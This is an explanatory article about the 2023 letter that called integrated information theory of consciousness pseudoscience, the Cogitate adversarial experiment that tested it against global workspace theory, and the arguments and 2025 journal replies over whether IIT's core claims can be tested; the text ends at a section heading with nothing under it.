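# Responses to the letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, and its 2025 publication in Nature Neuroscience

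## The theory, the experiment and the 2023 letter

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness, or what it is like to have experiences such as seeing a colour or feeling a pain. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed it, and it is one of the most widely discussed of dozens of such theories. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, after a large brain-imaging experiment had tested it against a rival theory and the results had made headlines. Supporters of IIT objected, as did some researchers who reject the theory. In March 2025, the journal Nature Neuroscience published a longer version of the charge and two replies.

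### How IIT works

Tononi starts from experience and asks what a physical system would have to be like to have it. Most neuroscientists who study consciousness start instead with the brain and ask what in it produces experience.

In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) list five axioms, which are features they take to be true of every conceivable experience. An experience exists for the person who has it. It is specific, in that it is this experience and not another. It is unitary, so someone looking at a bedroom sees one room rather than separate left and right halves. It is definite, meaning that it has a border; the visual field, for example, does not extend to the back of the head. It is also structured, so a hand is experienced as belonging to a body and resting on a book. Tononi and Boly hold that anyone can confirm these features by introspection.

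They then give each axiom a physical counterpart, a "postulate". "Physical" here means only cause-effect power, the ability of a set of units such as neurons to have effects and be affected. Under these postulates, a conscious system must act on itself, in a specific way, as a whole that does not reduce to its parts, with a definite set of units and an internal structure. The step from axioms to postulates is an inference, and Tononi and Boly acknowledge that it relies on further assumptions, so a reader could accept all five axioms and still doubt the postulates.

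The unity requirement leads to the theory's best-known quantity, Φ (phi), which measures how integrated a system's causal structure is beyond what its parts have separately. Calculating it requires knowing how the system would respond to every possible disturbance, expressed as the probability of each possible next state given the current one. The theorist then divides the system, replaces the signals that crossed the divide with noise, and checks how much the probabilities change. The division that changes them least determines the value of Φ.

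In a system of two units that are each either on or off, Φ is zero if each unit repeats its own last state, because separating them changes nothing. If each unit instead copies the other's last state, the present state of the pair determines its next state. Separating the units would then leave each one equally likely to be on or off next. Φ is above zero in this case because the pair has a causal power that the two units lack on their own.

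According to integrated information theory (IIT), the physical basis of consciousness is the set of units in the brain with the highest value of Φ. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes IIT as an identity theory, in which the experience is the causal structure and Φ gives its quantity.

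Φ depends on what the units would do if disturbed, not on what they are doing, so a network could in principle have a high Φ while idle. Intelligence and behaviour are not part of the calculation. Tononi and Boly conclude that present-day computers would experience nothing even if they could do everything people do. They also do not think that everything is conscious. In their view, apples, tables and planets probably fail the postulates because they are not maximally integrated wholes.

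In practice, nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, because a system of n on-off units has 2ⁿ possible states, and 300 neurons already have more states than the observable universe has atoms. IIT's proponents argue instead from anatomy. They expect the maximum of Φ to lie mainly at the back of the cortex, in a "hot zone" where neurons form dense, grid-like networks.

Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), the rival in the experiment, comes from Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France and his colleagues. In their account, the brain handles most information in separate local circuits, without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it passes a threshold and a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, amplifies it and broadcasts it widely. They call this event ignition. Dehaene therefore sees consciousness as something a brain does with information,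 while Tononi sees it as a structure that a brain has, regardless of what the brain is doing.

### The Cogitate experiment

In 2018 supporters of both theories began planning a joint test with neutral researchers. In this kind of study, called an adversarial collaboration, the rivals agree in advance on the experiments and on what would count against each theory. The group took the name Cogitate Consortium. Its neutral members collected and analysed the data, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the work.

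*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of the consortium's two experiments. Participants watched for two targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each clearly visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Half the pictures in each block came from categories irrelevant to the task, which let the researchers separate brain activity that goes with seeing from activity that goes with doing the task.

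The team recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, in 120 participants and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the brain's magnetic fields, in 102. For another 34, all epilepsy patients, it used electrodes already implanted inside their skulls. These groups add up to 256 people. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025) lists seven laboratories, while the New York Times (2025) reported 267 volunteers and eight laboratories.

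The two camps committed themselves to opposing predictions on three points.

| Question | IIT's proponents predicted | GNWT's proponents predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity carry information about what a person sees? | Chiefly at the back of the cortex; prefrontal activity adds nothing | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Category: both regions. Orientation: the back, with only a faint and doubtful prefrontal signal |
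| How long does the activity last? | At the back, as long as the picture is in view | Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it vanishes | Sustained activity at the back; a prefrontal burst at the start but none at the end |
| Which regions synchronise? | Visual areas at the back, throughout the experience | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither; an exploratory measure fitted GNWT better |

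On the first question, a computer program could tell from the implanted electrodes whether a patient was seeing a face or an object. It was right more than 95 per cent of the time using signals from the back of the brain and about 70 per cent using prefrontal signals, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test mattered more for GNWT than for IIT. IIT's proponents had classed it as non-critical in advance, arguing that their theory concerns the information a system has for itself, not what an outsider can read from it.

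GNWT did worst on the second question, where none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found that pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so an insensitive method is an unlikely explanation. IIT passed, but on limited evidence. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain showed activity that tracked how long the picture was shown, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen.

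IIT failed most clearly on synchrony, which was brief between visual areas and at the wrong frequencies. Only 12 electrodes sat in the early visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and the consortium accepted that poor sampling might explain the result. It still described the result as the most direct challenge to IIT, because if the state of a network, including its connections, determines an experience, a lasting experience should come with lasting connectivity.

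The consortium declined to name a winner. It first presented the results in New York, during the annual meeting that the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (2023) held at New York University from 22 to 25 June 2023. More than 800 people filled the auditorium, according to The New York Times (2023). Dehaene told them he was "quite happy" with the outcome, and Melanie Boly, speaking for IIT, said the results overall confirmed its predictions. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, another supporter of IIT, also conceded a bet he had made with the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998 that science would find a neural marker of consciousness within 25 years. He gave Chalmers wine. The consortium posted its results online and submitted them to Nature. The letter came out while the paper was under review, and Nature published the paper on 30 April 2025.

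### The letter and its argument

One of Nature's reviewers was Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist then at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, who has his own theory of consciousness. In his July 2023 review, which he put online in August, he doubted that the project "really tests the theories in a meaningful way". He and nine other named authors then drafted "The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness as Pseudoscience" and posted it on PsyArXiv, a site for psychology papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* dates it to 15 September 2023, while The Conversation dates it to 16 September.

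The 124 signatories used the collective name IIT-Concerned. Most of the drafters were scientists, but the philosophers Patricia Churchland, Daniel Dennett, Peter Carruthers and Keith Frankish also signed. The philosophy news site Daily Nous reproduced most of the letter in *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023).

The signatories objected to news coverage of the June results that gave the impression that IIT was a leading theory and that the experiment had tested it. They called the work skilful but argued that it had tested only "some idiosyncratic predictions made by certain theorists", which had no real logical connection to IIT's core claims, namely its axioms and its identification of consciousness with integrated causal structure.

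The consortium's papers partly support this objection. Seven months before the letter, Melloni and colleagues had called the location of consciousness at the back of the brain an "auxiliary prediction" of IIT. Ferrante and colleagues later agreed that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, and that a theorist faced with bad results could change the brain area and keep the core. They also noted that other theories share the prediction about the back of the brain, so confirming it would have given little support to IIT in particular. The objection is weaker against the other two tests. Melloni and colleagues had derived the prediction about duration from the identity claim itself, since a structure identical to the experience should last as long as the experience does. The prediction about synchrony, the one that failed, is more specific to IIT.

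The signatories then discussed what IIT implies outside the adult human brain. They wrote that under the theory, an inactive grid of connected logic gates that performs no useful computation could be conscious, possibly more so than a human being. Organoids, small clumps of tissue grown in a dish from human cells, would probably be conscious, as would human fetuses at very early stages, and on some interpretations plants might be too. The claim about logic gates is the hardest case, and it follows from IIT's definition of Φ, which depends on what a system could do rather than what it does. Citing earlier critics, the signatories wrote that such claims had been "widely considered untestable, unscientific". A bizarre claim can still be testable, however, and the passage gives no separate argument that observations could never bear on these ones.

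They also said they were speaking out in public because IIT, if "either proven or perceived by the public as such", would affect the care of coma patients and debates about AI sentience and its regulation, stem cell research, experiments on animals and organoids, and abortion (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2023). The complaint about headlines carried so much weight in the letter because public perception alone could have these effects, whether or not the theory was true.

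The signatories concluded that the pseudoscience label should apply to IIT until "the theory as a whole" was empirically testable. They ruled out any defence that relied on "hand-picked auxiliary components" which other theories share or which researchers already know to be true. Their verdict was provisional, and they did not deny IIT all intellectual merit. But they set a demanding standard, since scientists commonly test a theory through particular predictions, with the help of extra assumptions, rather than all at once.

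The letter also did not clearly define pseudoscience. Lau later told Scientific American that he meant something without much scientific support that "masquerades as if it is already very scientifically established". He said some of his co-authors instead used the term because they thought IIT's core assumptions were impossible to test. These charges are separate, since a testable theory can still be oversold. Evidence that IIT makes testable predictions would therefore answer those co-authors' objection but not Lau's complaint about publicity.

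The signatories had different reasons for signing. One of them wrote in the PAC Lab's *Statement on the IIT Letter* that 124 people probably had 124 motives. The first motive he gave for himself was how some proponents repeatedly described IIT in the popular press. Lau did not expect a consensus in the field, but he hoped the letter would reach young researchers, policymakers, journal editors and funders, who he thought were too easily swayed by the media.

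## The first replies: is the theory leading, tested and testable?

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who did his doctorate with Tononi but no longer works on IIT, answered the letter the day after it appeared. He went through it line by line in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. Tim Bayne, a philosopher, and Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, replied later.

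None of the three wrote as a believer in the theory. Hoel had just published a book that describes IIT's failures and limits, Bayne had criticised the theory, and Seth called it "very likely wrong". Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University, who co-led the Cogitate experiment, also objected to the letter, without saying whether she thought IIT was true. Koch, who supports IIT, told Scientific American that it might turn out to be wrong but its assumptions were very clear.

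### IIT's standing in the field

The signatories disputed that IIT was a leading theory. In reply, Bayne and Seth both cited a survey in which nearly half the respondents had called it promising. Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, including Seth, report the results in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*. They analysed answers from 166 people who studied consciousness and had attended the field's main conference in 2018 or 2019. About 39 per cent were graduate students.

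Respondents rated each of ten theories on a five-point scale, and the questionnaire did not define "promising". IIT got a favourable rating from 44.9 per cent. Three approaches did better: predictive processing (61.3 per cent), which explains perception through the brain's predictions about its input; global workspace theory (58.0); and higher-order theories (53.8), in which a mental state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. Most respondents called at least three theories promising, so the figure for IIT does not mean that nearly half the field chose it over the other theories. Opinions of IIT also varied more than opinions of any other theory.

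IIT again came fourth in a later survey. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, asked 247 people at two conferences in 2025 which theories they found most promising, and let them choose several. IIT got 26 per cent and global workspace theory 39 per cent. IIT's figure was lower than in the earlier survey, but this doesn't indicate a decline, because the question was stricter and the list of theories was longer.

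Bayne added in The Conversation that IIT was one of four theories in a keynote debate at the field's 2022 conference, and by one count the third most discussed in the scientific literature. All this makes IIT a leading theory in the sense of a prominent one. Lau asked whether academics had accepted IIT first, or whether "popular noise" had forced them to acknowledge it. A survey of opinion cannot show which happened. The 2018–2019 survey answers came before the headlines of June 2023, so those headlines could not have influenced them, but Lau and his co-authors were complaining about years of promotion.

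Hoel checked the five news stories the signatories cited. None called IIT "dominant" or "well-established", and the two that used "leading" applied the word to both IIT and its rival. All five presented the results as ambiguous. The New York Times called them "mixed", and The Economist reported that nobody had won definitively, though IIT "seemed to have won on points". Hoel concluded that the letter's whole motivation was wrong.

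His check shows that "scientific misinformation" was a poor description of these articles. But the signatories had also complained that journalists presented the experiment as a test of IIT that partly supported it, and the articles did present it that way. Whether they were right to depends on what the experiment tested.

### What the experiment could count against

Mudrik told Scientific American that her team had tested IIT and falsified one of its predictions. When the study appeared in Nature in 2025, Joel Snyder, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and one of the letter's defenders, told The New York Times that other theories could have generated the same predictions. For that reason, he did not consider the experiment a precise test of either theory.

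Both can be right. Suppose that a theory, together with some extra assumptions, implies a certain result. If the result does not appear, the theory or one of the assumptions is wrong, no matter how many other theories implied the same result. If it does appear, it supports every theory that implied it about equally, so it gives little reason to prefer one of them.

Snyder's objection therefore weakens the results that supported IIT, such as the sustained activity at the back of the cortex. It has much less effect on the failed prediction about synchrony, which is the result that supports Mudrik's claim. IIT's proponents can still blame that failure on an extra assumption or on sparse sampling of the early visual areas. Lau told the newspaper in 2025 that he did not get the impression that the results had "done anything to the theories".

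Hoel accepted that many theories could have produced the predictions, but he blamed the limits of brain imaging and said the same was true of GNWT. The philosopher Jonathan Birch sees a deeper obstacle. In *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part II*, he points out that Tononi and his colleagues treat conscious minds as the foundation of reality and hold that neurons exist only in a derived sense, as they appear to other observers. GNWT belongs to a materialist picture in which the brain comes first. He thinks scans can test particular conjectures within either picture but cannot decide between the two. If he is right, no brain-imaging study could meet the signatories' demand for a test of "the theory as a whole."

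### The unfolding argument

Some signatories made the stronger claim that nobody could ever test IIT's core. Hoel traced this part of the letter to two papers it cites. One concerns perfectly symmetrical systems, for which IIT gives conflicting answers about where a consciousness begins and ends. Hoel replied that perfect symmetry does not occur in nature.

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) poses the more serious challenge. IIT requires a conscious system to act on itself. In a network whose signals only travel forward, later units never affect earlier ones, so Φ is zero. Yet such a network can behave exactly like one with loops.

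In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) designed two example circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight coins. Each circuit has three bits, each 0 or 1, so it has eight possible states, one for each step of the count. The circuits differ in which pattern of bits stands for which number of coins.

| Coins inserted | Loop-free circuit (Φ = 0) | Looped circuit (Φ > 0) |
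|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 110 | 101 |
| 4 | 001 | 111 |
| 5 | 101 | 011 |
| 6 | 011 | 001 |
| 7 | 111 | 100 |
| 8 | 000, barrier lifts | 000, barrier lifts |

In the loop-free circuit, the left-hand bit flips with every coin. The middle bit flips only when the left-hand bit is 1, and the right-hand bit flips only when both others are 1. Influence runs only from left to right.

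In the looped circuit, the left-hand and right-hand bits affect each other. The states for two coins (010) and five coins (011) differ only in the right-hand bit, but the next coin turns the left-hand bit to 1 in one case and leaves it at 0 in the other, so the right-hand bit affects the left-hand one. The states for one coin (110) and two coins (010) differ only in the left-hand bit, but the next coin leaves the right-hand bit at 0 in the first case and turns it to 1 in the second, so the left-hand bit also affects the right-hand one. Hanson and Walker calculated that Φ is above zero in all eight states of this circuit. A driver putting in coins would notice no difference between the two tollbooths, but under IIT only the one with the looped circuit is minimally conscious.

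Doerig and colleagues apply the same reasoning to brains. Mathematicians have proved that networks with or without loops can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes, though those without loops usually need many more units. An experiment on consciousness also has inputs, such as pictures, and outputs, such as words or button presses.

If surgeons replaced the looped circuits a patient uses for hearing with a loop-free implant that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain, the patient would describe the sound of rain exactly as before. If researchers accept those reports, the change in causal structure has made no difference to the experience and IIT is false. If IIT's proponents insist that the experience has changed, no experiment that relies on reports could prove them wrong, and the only reason to believe them would be IIT itself. Doerig and colleagues also describe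 how to add a high-Φ device to a network and then cancel its effect on the output, so that any behaviour can occur with any amount of Φ.

IIT's proponents accept the mathematics. They had already published their own matched pair of networks in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, and *Consciousness* (2014) says that a loop-free system that behaved just like a human being would be a "perfect" zombie. The dispute is over what may count as evidence. Doerig and colleagues rule out in advance using brain activity as a sign of consciousness, because the link between the two is what a theory has to explain. *When philosophical nuance matters* objects that they describe what a system does too coarsely, and so leave out the organisation that IIT treats as important.

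In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in reply to their critics that IIT bases its axioms on what people report about their own experience, but such reports are no guide to experience if IIT is true. A loop-free copy of Tononi, for example, would affirm all five axioms as firmly as he does. Tononi could answer that he knows his own experience directly, without consulting his reports of it, but other researchers could not check this.

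The argument still does not show that IIT is untestable in principle. Its conclusion is that IIT is either false or untestable, depending on whether its proponents accept reports as evidence against it. In human beings, whose reports researchers already trust, IIT makes predictions that could fail, such as a fall in Φ during dreamless sleep. Doerig and colleagues accept that a practical stand-in for Φ is low in coma and high in waking life, and that it may be a useful marker, but they think it tracks how efficiently a brain processes information. Reports cannot settle whether consciousness is the causal structure or only accompanies it in brains like ours. This gap is narrower than the letter suggested, but it concerns the theory's central claim. The signatories later focused on it in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025), which argues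 that IIT's core claims are "untestable even in principle".

### Whether other theories share the problem

Hoel's main answer to the signatories was that "IIT's problems are your problems". He was relying on a result he had already worked out with the mathematician Johannes Kleiner. Their 2020 paper, *Falsification and consciousness*, divides the data from an experiment into two parts. A theory uses internal data *i*, such as a brain scan, to predict a set of possible experiences, pred(*i*). The experimenter uses report data *r* to infer an experience, inf(*r*). The theory fails if inf(*r*) is not in pred(*i*).

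If the internal data can vary while the reports stay the same, there will be two systems with the same *r* whose internal data, *i* and *i*′, lead to predictions with nothing in common. The single experience inferred from *r* cannot belong to both pred(*i*) and pred(*i*′), so either the theory is wrong about at least one of the systems or the reports are misleading. Kleiner and Hoel call this the substitution argument, and the unfolding argument is a special case of it.

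A theorist could avoid the clash by making the predictions depend entirely on the reports, for instance by counting as conscious whatever a person can report. Predictions and reports would then always agree, so the theory would be unfalsifiable. Other sciences rarely face this choice. A physicist can predict a temperature from the measured motion of molecules and check it with a thermometer, but no instrument measures experience separately from what a physical system does.

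Doerig and colleagues thought workspace and higher-order theories were safe, because they identify consciousness with a function that many kinds of wiring could carry out. For example, a loop-free network could still broadcast information by copying it from layer to layer, where other processes could read it. But Kleiner and Hoel allow more drastic substitutions, such as replacing the brain with a general-purpose computer that gives the same reports. If that computer has no workspace, workspace theory faces the same problem as IIT. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends the argument to computational theories by replacing a program with the shortest one that computes the same function.

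*No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) disputes that the problem is universal, offering a proof that no such substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. Hanson and Walker propose a measure called group complexity, which is the same for both tollbooths because it ignores how a circuit encodes its states. They argue that evidence could count against this measure, for instance if group complexity rose when a system fell asleep.

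The reply "Your problem as well" is therefore a good answer to the charge that IIT is uniquely defective. Bernard Baars, who developed global workspace theory, signed the letter, and Lau has a theory of his own. If they call IIT pseudoscience because nobody can test its core, they should explain how their own theories do better. Bayne made the point more mildly, writing that testing any theory of consciousness requires disputed assumptions about how experience shows itself.

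This answer does little to defend IIT, though, because a fault isn't removed by being shared with other theories. IIT is also more open to the objection than most theories. Its proponents openly hold that two systems with identical behaviour can differ completely in consciousness, whereas a workspace theorist can accept that any system that broadcasts information in the right way is conscious, however it is wired.

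### Idle circuits, early fetuses and useful mistakes

The signatories' most striking example was the inactive grid of logic gates. IIT's proponents write in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that a dynamically "dead" system, whose state never changes, may still have an experience of "pure presence". That fits the definition of Φ, which depends on what the gates would do if something disturbed them.

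Hoel and Seth both played the example down. Hoel said that the grid would have only a bare awareness of space, and that the details depend on the version of the theory. Seth wrote that its consciousness might be "very minimal". These replies do not fully answer the letter's point that the grid might be more conscious than a person. Doerig and colleagues note that Tononi has agreed that such grids can have Φ as high as one likes. If Φ is the quantity of consciousness, a large enough grid would have more of it than a human being, however simple its experience.

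The prediction that an idle grid is conscious cannot be checked against behaviour, because the grid does nothing and gives no reports. For this reason, Kleiner and Hoel argue that a counterintuitive prediction cannot by itself show a theory to be false. The common-sense view that the grid is not conscious may be a poor guide, because common sense about minds comes from people and animals rather than circuits.

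Seth compared the grid to the singularities implied by general relativity, which nobody can observe, although physicists can test the theory in other ways. The comparison shows that a theory can have an untestable consequence and still be scientific, but it does not make the grid's consciousness credible. Physicists have confirmed the equations of general relativity where the effects are observable, while nobody has yet been able to calculate Φ for a brain.

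Hoel also argued that other theories would produce equally strange cases if their supporters stated them as precisely. For example, if someone defined a workspace exactly, it would be possible to build an absurdly large mechanical bulletin board that met the definition. This is plausible, but it remains a prediction until someone writes such a definition.

The signatories mistakenly cited a paper that Bayne had co-written to support their claim that IIT makes very early fetuses conscious. Bayne replied that, according to the paper, no major theory, including IIT, puts the start of consciousness before 26 weeks of gestation. His correction removes the support they cited but may not settle whether IIT has this implication. He also writes that IIT gives even very simple systems some degree of consciousness, and it is not obvious why a fetus's first looped circuits would have none.

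Some of the implications on the letter's list are closer to expert opinion than the signatories' tone suggested. In the survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 13 per cent of respondents thought that consciousness begins before 24 weeks, and 21 per cent thought that some plants are conscious. These are minority views from a self-selected sample of people who attend the field's conferences, some of whom had never written about consciousness.

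Seth went further and defended IIT's strangeness as a merit. He argued in Nautilus that a theory can be wrong and still be useful, and that science may not be able to explain consciousness without "some radically creative thinking". He and his colleagues, for example, have developed "weak IIT", which is less ambitious than the original theory but provides measures that researchers can apply to data. Early versions of IIT also inspired Marcello Massimini's work on measuring the level of consciousness in brain-injured patients, although Seth accepts that the results fit other theories too.

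These are good reasons to keep working on IIT, whether or not anyone can test its core claims, though they do not address Lau's complaint about publicity. Seth agreed that researchers should avoid over-claiming, but he thought a theory's scientific status should not depend on how its supporters talk about it.

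## The 2025 article and its replies: what would make a theory pseudoscience?

The 2023 letter did not define pseudoscience, so readers could not tell which of its complaints was meant to justify the label. Matthew Owen, a philosopher who had once worked under Koch, addressed this in a 2023 post on the Blog of the APA, *In defense of scientifically and philosophically (not politically) critiquing neurobiological theories*. Owen doubted that IIT was true and thought it reasonable to question how its predictions followed from its core claims. But he wrote that several theories often fit the same data, and that scientists then ask which one explains the data best. He added that anyone who thinks a theory lacks support can simply call it "unproven".

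By then the drafters had added a note to the letter promising a fuller explanation in an article. Lau had also posted his own definition of pseudoscience. The group used a different one in the article, which Nature Neuroscience published in March 2025.

### Three definitions

The neuroscientist Nicole Rust quoted Lau's definition of pseudoscience on social media. Lau defines it as important claims with far-reaching implications that are presented as tested and established, even though science does not support them and probably will not in the foreseeable future, "perhaps even in principle". He called flat-earth theory more "harmless" than IIT because leading journals and newspapers do not keep presenting it as well tested.

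Lau also listed features that IIT shares with other pseudosciences, such as needlessly complex language, dependence on a few authoritative figures, and proponents who discuss the theory in public with religious leaders. These features are weak evidence, since quantum mechanics is also hard to read and scientists are free to talk to religious leaders. His more serious claim is that IIT does not respond to empirical challenges.

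The 2025 comment cites a standard reference, Sven Ove Hansson's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hansson distinguishes three words that people often use interchangeably. "Non-scientific" covers everything outside science, including religion and metaphysics. "Unscientific" implies a conflict with science and includes the honest mistakes of competent scientists. "Pseudoscientific" is narrower still, and many writers apply it to a claim that is not scientific but whose main proponents try to make it seem scientific.

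Hansson finds this definition too broad because it would include ordinary scientific fraud, so he also requires that the claim belong to a non-scientific doctrine. For example, a biochemist who does careless work on several unrelated topics is doing bad science, but people would call her work pseudoscience if she ran one careless experiment after another and read each as proof that a protein has a role in muscle contraction that other scientists reject. Hansson also describes a looser usage, in which a doctrine can be pseudoscience even if its proponents don't call it science, as long as they present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject.

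In the 2025 comment, a theory is pseudoscience if its claims are untestable in principle and its proponents falsely present them as science. This follows the basic two-part definition, with untestability as the criterion for an unscientific claim, though Hansson treats the choice of criterion as controversial. The three definitions classify some cases differently.

| Case | Lau | The 2025 comment | Hansson |
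|---|---|---|---|
| A testable theory makes important claims with little support or prospect of any, and its proponents call it established | Pseudoscience | Not pseudoscience | Not pseudoscience on these grounds alone |
| A theory is untestable in principle, and its proponents call it science | Pseudoscience, if its claims are important and pose as established | Pseudoscience | Pseudoscience, if untestable doctrines are not scientific |
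| A theory is untestable in principle, and its proponents call it philosophy | Not pseudoscience | Not pseudoscience | Not pseudoscience, except in the looser usage if they present it as the most reliable knowledge |

### From the letter to the article

In June 2024 Lau told the science journalist Per Snaprud that his co-authors had debated whether to keep the word "pseudoscience". "We voted," he said. "And the answer is yes." *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers* (Snaprud, 2024) also reports that Renzo Lanfranco, a signatory at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, thought the word should stay in the article but perhaps not in the title. The question in the published title is what makes a theory "unscientific", and the summary applies the same word to IIT.

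The article also has a narrower target than the letter, which demanded a test of "the theory as a whole" and discussed headlines, organoids and abortion. The article concentrates on IIT's core claims, so it no longer requires the theory's proponents to test everything at once. It does not criticize "weak IIT", which looks for correlations between brain dynamics and experience without claiming that the two are identical.

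The 2025 article lists five named authors and 98 other members of the IIT-Concerned group, for a total of 103 people, compared with 124 signatories in 2023. The 98 include Lau and Megan Peters, who helped draft the letter, and Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, who developed the unfolding argument. Bernard Baars and Patricia Churchland signed the letter but are not on the later list. Their absence does not show that they changed their minds, because co-authoring a journal article requires more than signing a letter. The list also includes Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024, so it is not a record of current opinion.

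### The argument about Φ

IIT-Concerned and colleagues reason as follows:

1. IIT's axioms do not fix a formula for Φ.
2. Nobody can compute Φ for a brain.
3. Studies of brain complexity in sleep and anaesthesia are sound science, but they do not measure Φ.
4. IIT's core claims are therefore untestable in principle.

Some researchers sympathetic to IIT accept much of this. In *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) set out to correct unfair criticisms of the theory. Their co-authors include Seth, who co-wrote one of the journal's two replies. They reject the idea that IIT has nothing to offer science, but support the premises about Φ and in one respect go further than the critics.

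They write that even if the calculation were repaired, IIT's supporters would still have to prove that no other version of the formula fits the axioms. The axiom of unity, for example, does not specify how to measure the difference that a cut makes. Scientists in other fields often choose a formula because it fits the data, and IIT's proponents could do the same, but then the axioms would determine less of the theory than Tononi claims.

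The number of possible states makes Φ hard to compute for a brain, but Barrett and colleagues describe another obstacle that faster computers would not remove. The calculation requires the probability of each next state given the present state alone, but in many descriptions of a brain the present state does not determine those probabilities.

Suppose a neuron must rest for two time steps each time it fires, and a researcher records only whether it is firing or silent. A silent neuron may have fired one step ago and still be resting, or it may be ready to fire again, so its recorded state is not enough to determine the chance that it fires next. The theory requires a search through every way of dividing a system into units, time steps and states, and in many of these descriptions the next state will similarly depend on earlier states as well as the current one. Barrett and colleagues conclude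 that the calculation gives no answer for a brain.

One possible repair treats all past histories as equally likely, but the result does not always settle on a single value as the history gets longer. Another rebuilds the calculation to use only the present state, which would be a major change to the theory. Barrett and colleagues do not know whether any repair will work. So far, theorists have calculated Φ only for small artificial networks of on-off units. In 2023, a signatory at the University of Florida's PAC Lab had already complained that Φ was not well defined mathematically, and asked what he was supposed to tell American funding agencies about IIT's main claim.

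Massimini and other researchers studied sleep and anaesthesia with the perturbational complexity index. To calculate it, they stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response at the scalp. In people who are awake, the response spreads across the cortex and varies from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode. The index is a number that measures how varied the response is.

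Some of IIT's proponents describe such measures as approximations to Φ. Barrett and colleagues say the right word is "proxy". Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's, because physicists can calculate how much their predictions will differ for a given rocket. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, because no formula connects them. The complexity index is also a proxy, because Φ has no defined value for a brain that the index could be close to. Other proposed proxies for Φ can even move in opposite directions when one setting in a simple model changes.

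The sleep results therefore support the general idea that consciousness needs brain activity that is both connected and varied, but they don't show that an experience is identical to a causal structure.

### Does it follow that nobody could test the theory?

The premises show that nobody has tested IIT's central equation on a brain, and that nobody can with the theory in its present form. "Untestable in principle" is a much stronger description, because it means no possible observation could count against the claim.

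A theory can be testable even if we can't carry out its calculations. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but physicists can test the theory of molecular motion by measuring pressure and temperature. The lack of a definition of Φ is a worse problem, because the claim that a person's level of consciousness equals the Φ of part of the brain has no definite content until someone repairs the formula. A better formula could fill this gap, so the claim is better described as unfinished than as untestable in principle.

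Some of IIT's consequences, such as its explanation of why vision feels spread out in space, also do not depend on a value for Φ. In a grid of units connected to their neighbours, dividing a group of adjoining units always cuts a connection, while units that do not adjoin can be separated with no loss. The theory therefore counts only the adjoining groups as parts of the causal structure, and these groups overlap in the same pattern as patches of the visual field. Tononi and Boly say that this leads to predictions about the anatomy of the brain areas behind spatial experience. Evidence that the sense of space depends on tissue with no grid-like wiring would count against the theory. Confirming the predictions would be less informative, because researchers already know that visual areas contain grid-like maps and other theories can accept the same anatomy.

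Another adversarial collaboration, the INTREPID consortium, aims to test a more central claim of IIT. According to IIT, a silent neuron that can still fire belongs to the causal structure but a disabled one does not, so disabling silent neurons should change the experience. A theory that ties experience to brain activity alone predicts no difference. Barrett and colleagues say that a successful experiment would empirically test a core claim, although they note that real neurons are never completely silent.

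The participant's description of what they saw could not change if the disabled neurons would have stayed silent throughout, including while the participant was speaking. Every other neuron would fire as before and send the same signals to the muscles used in speech. If the description did change, some brain activity must have changed too, and rival theories could use that to explain the result. A specific change that IIT alone had predicted would still be useful evidence, but it would not separate the effect of causal structure from that of activity.

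This is the same obstacle as in the unfolding argument. It is a better reason to call IIT "untestable in principle" than the problems with computing Φ, because it would remain even with a perfect formula and a computer fast enough to use it. But Kleiner and Hoel showed that it affects other theories too.

### From "unscientific" to "pseudoscience"

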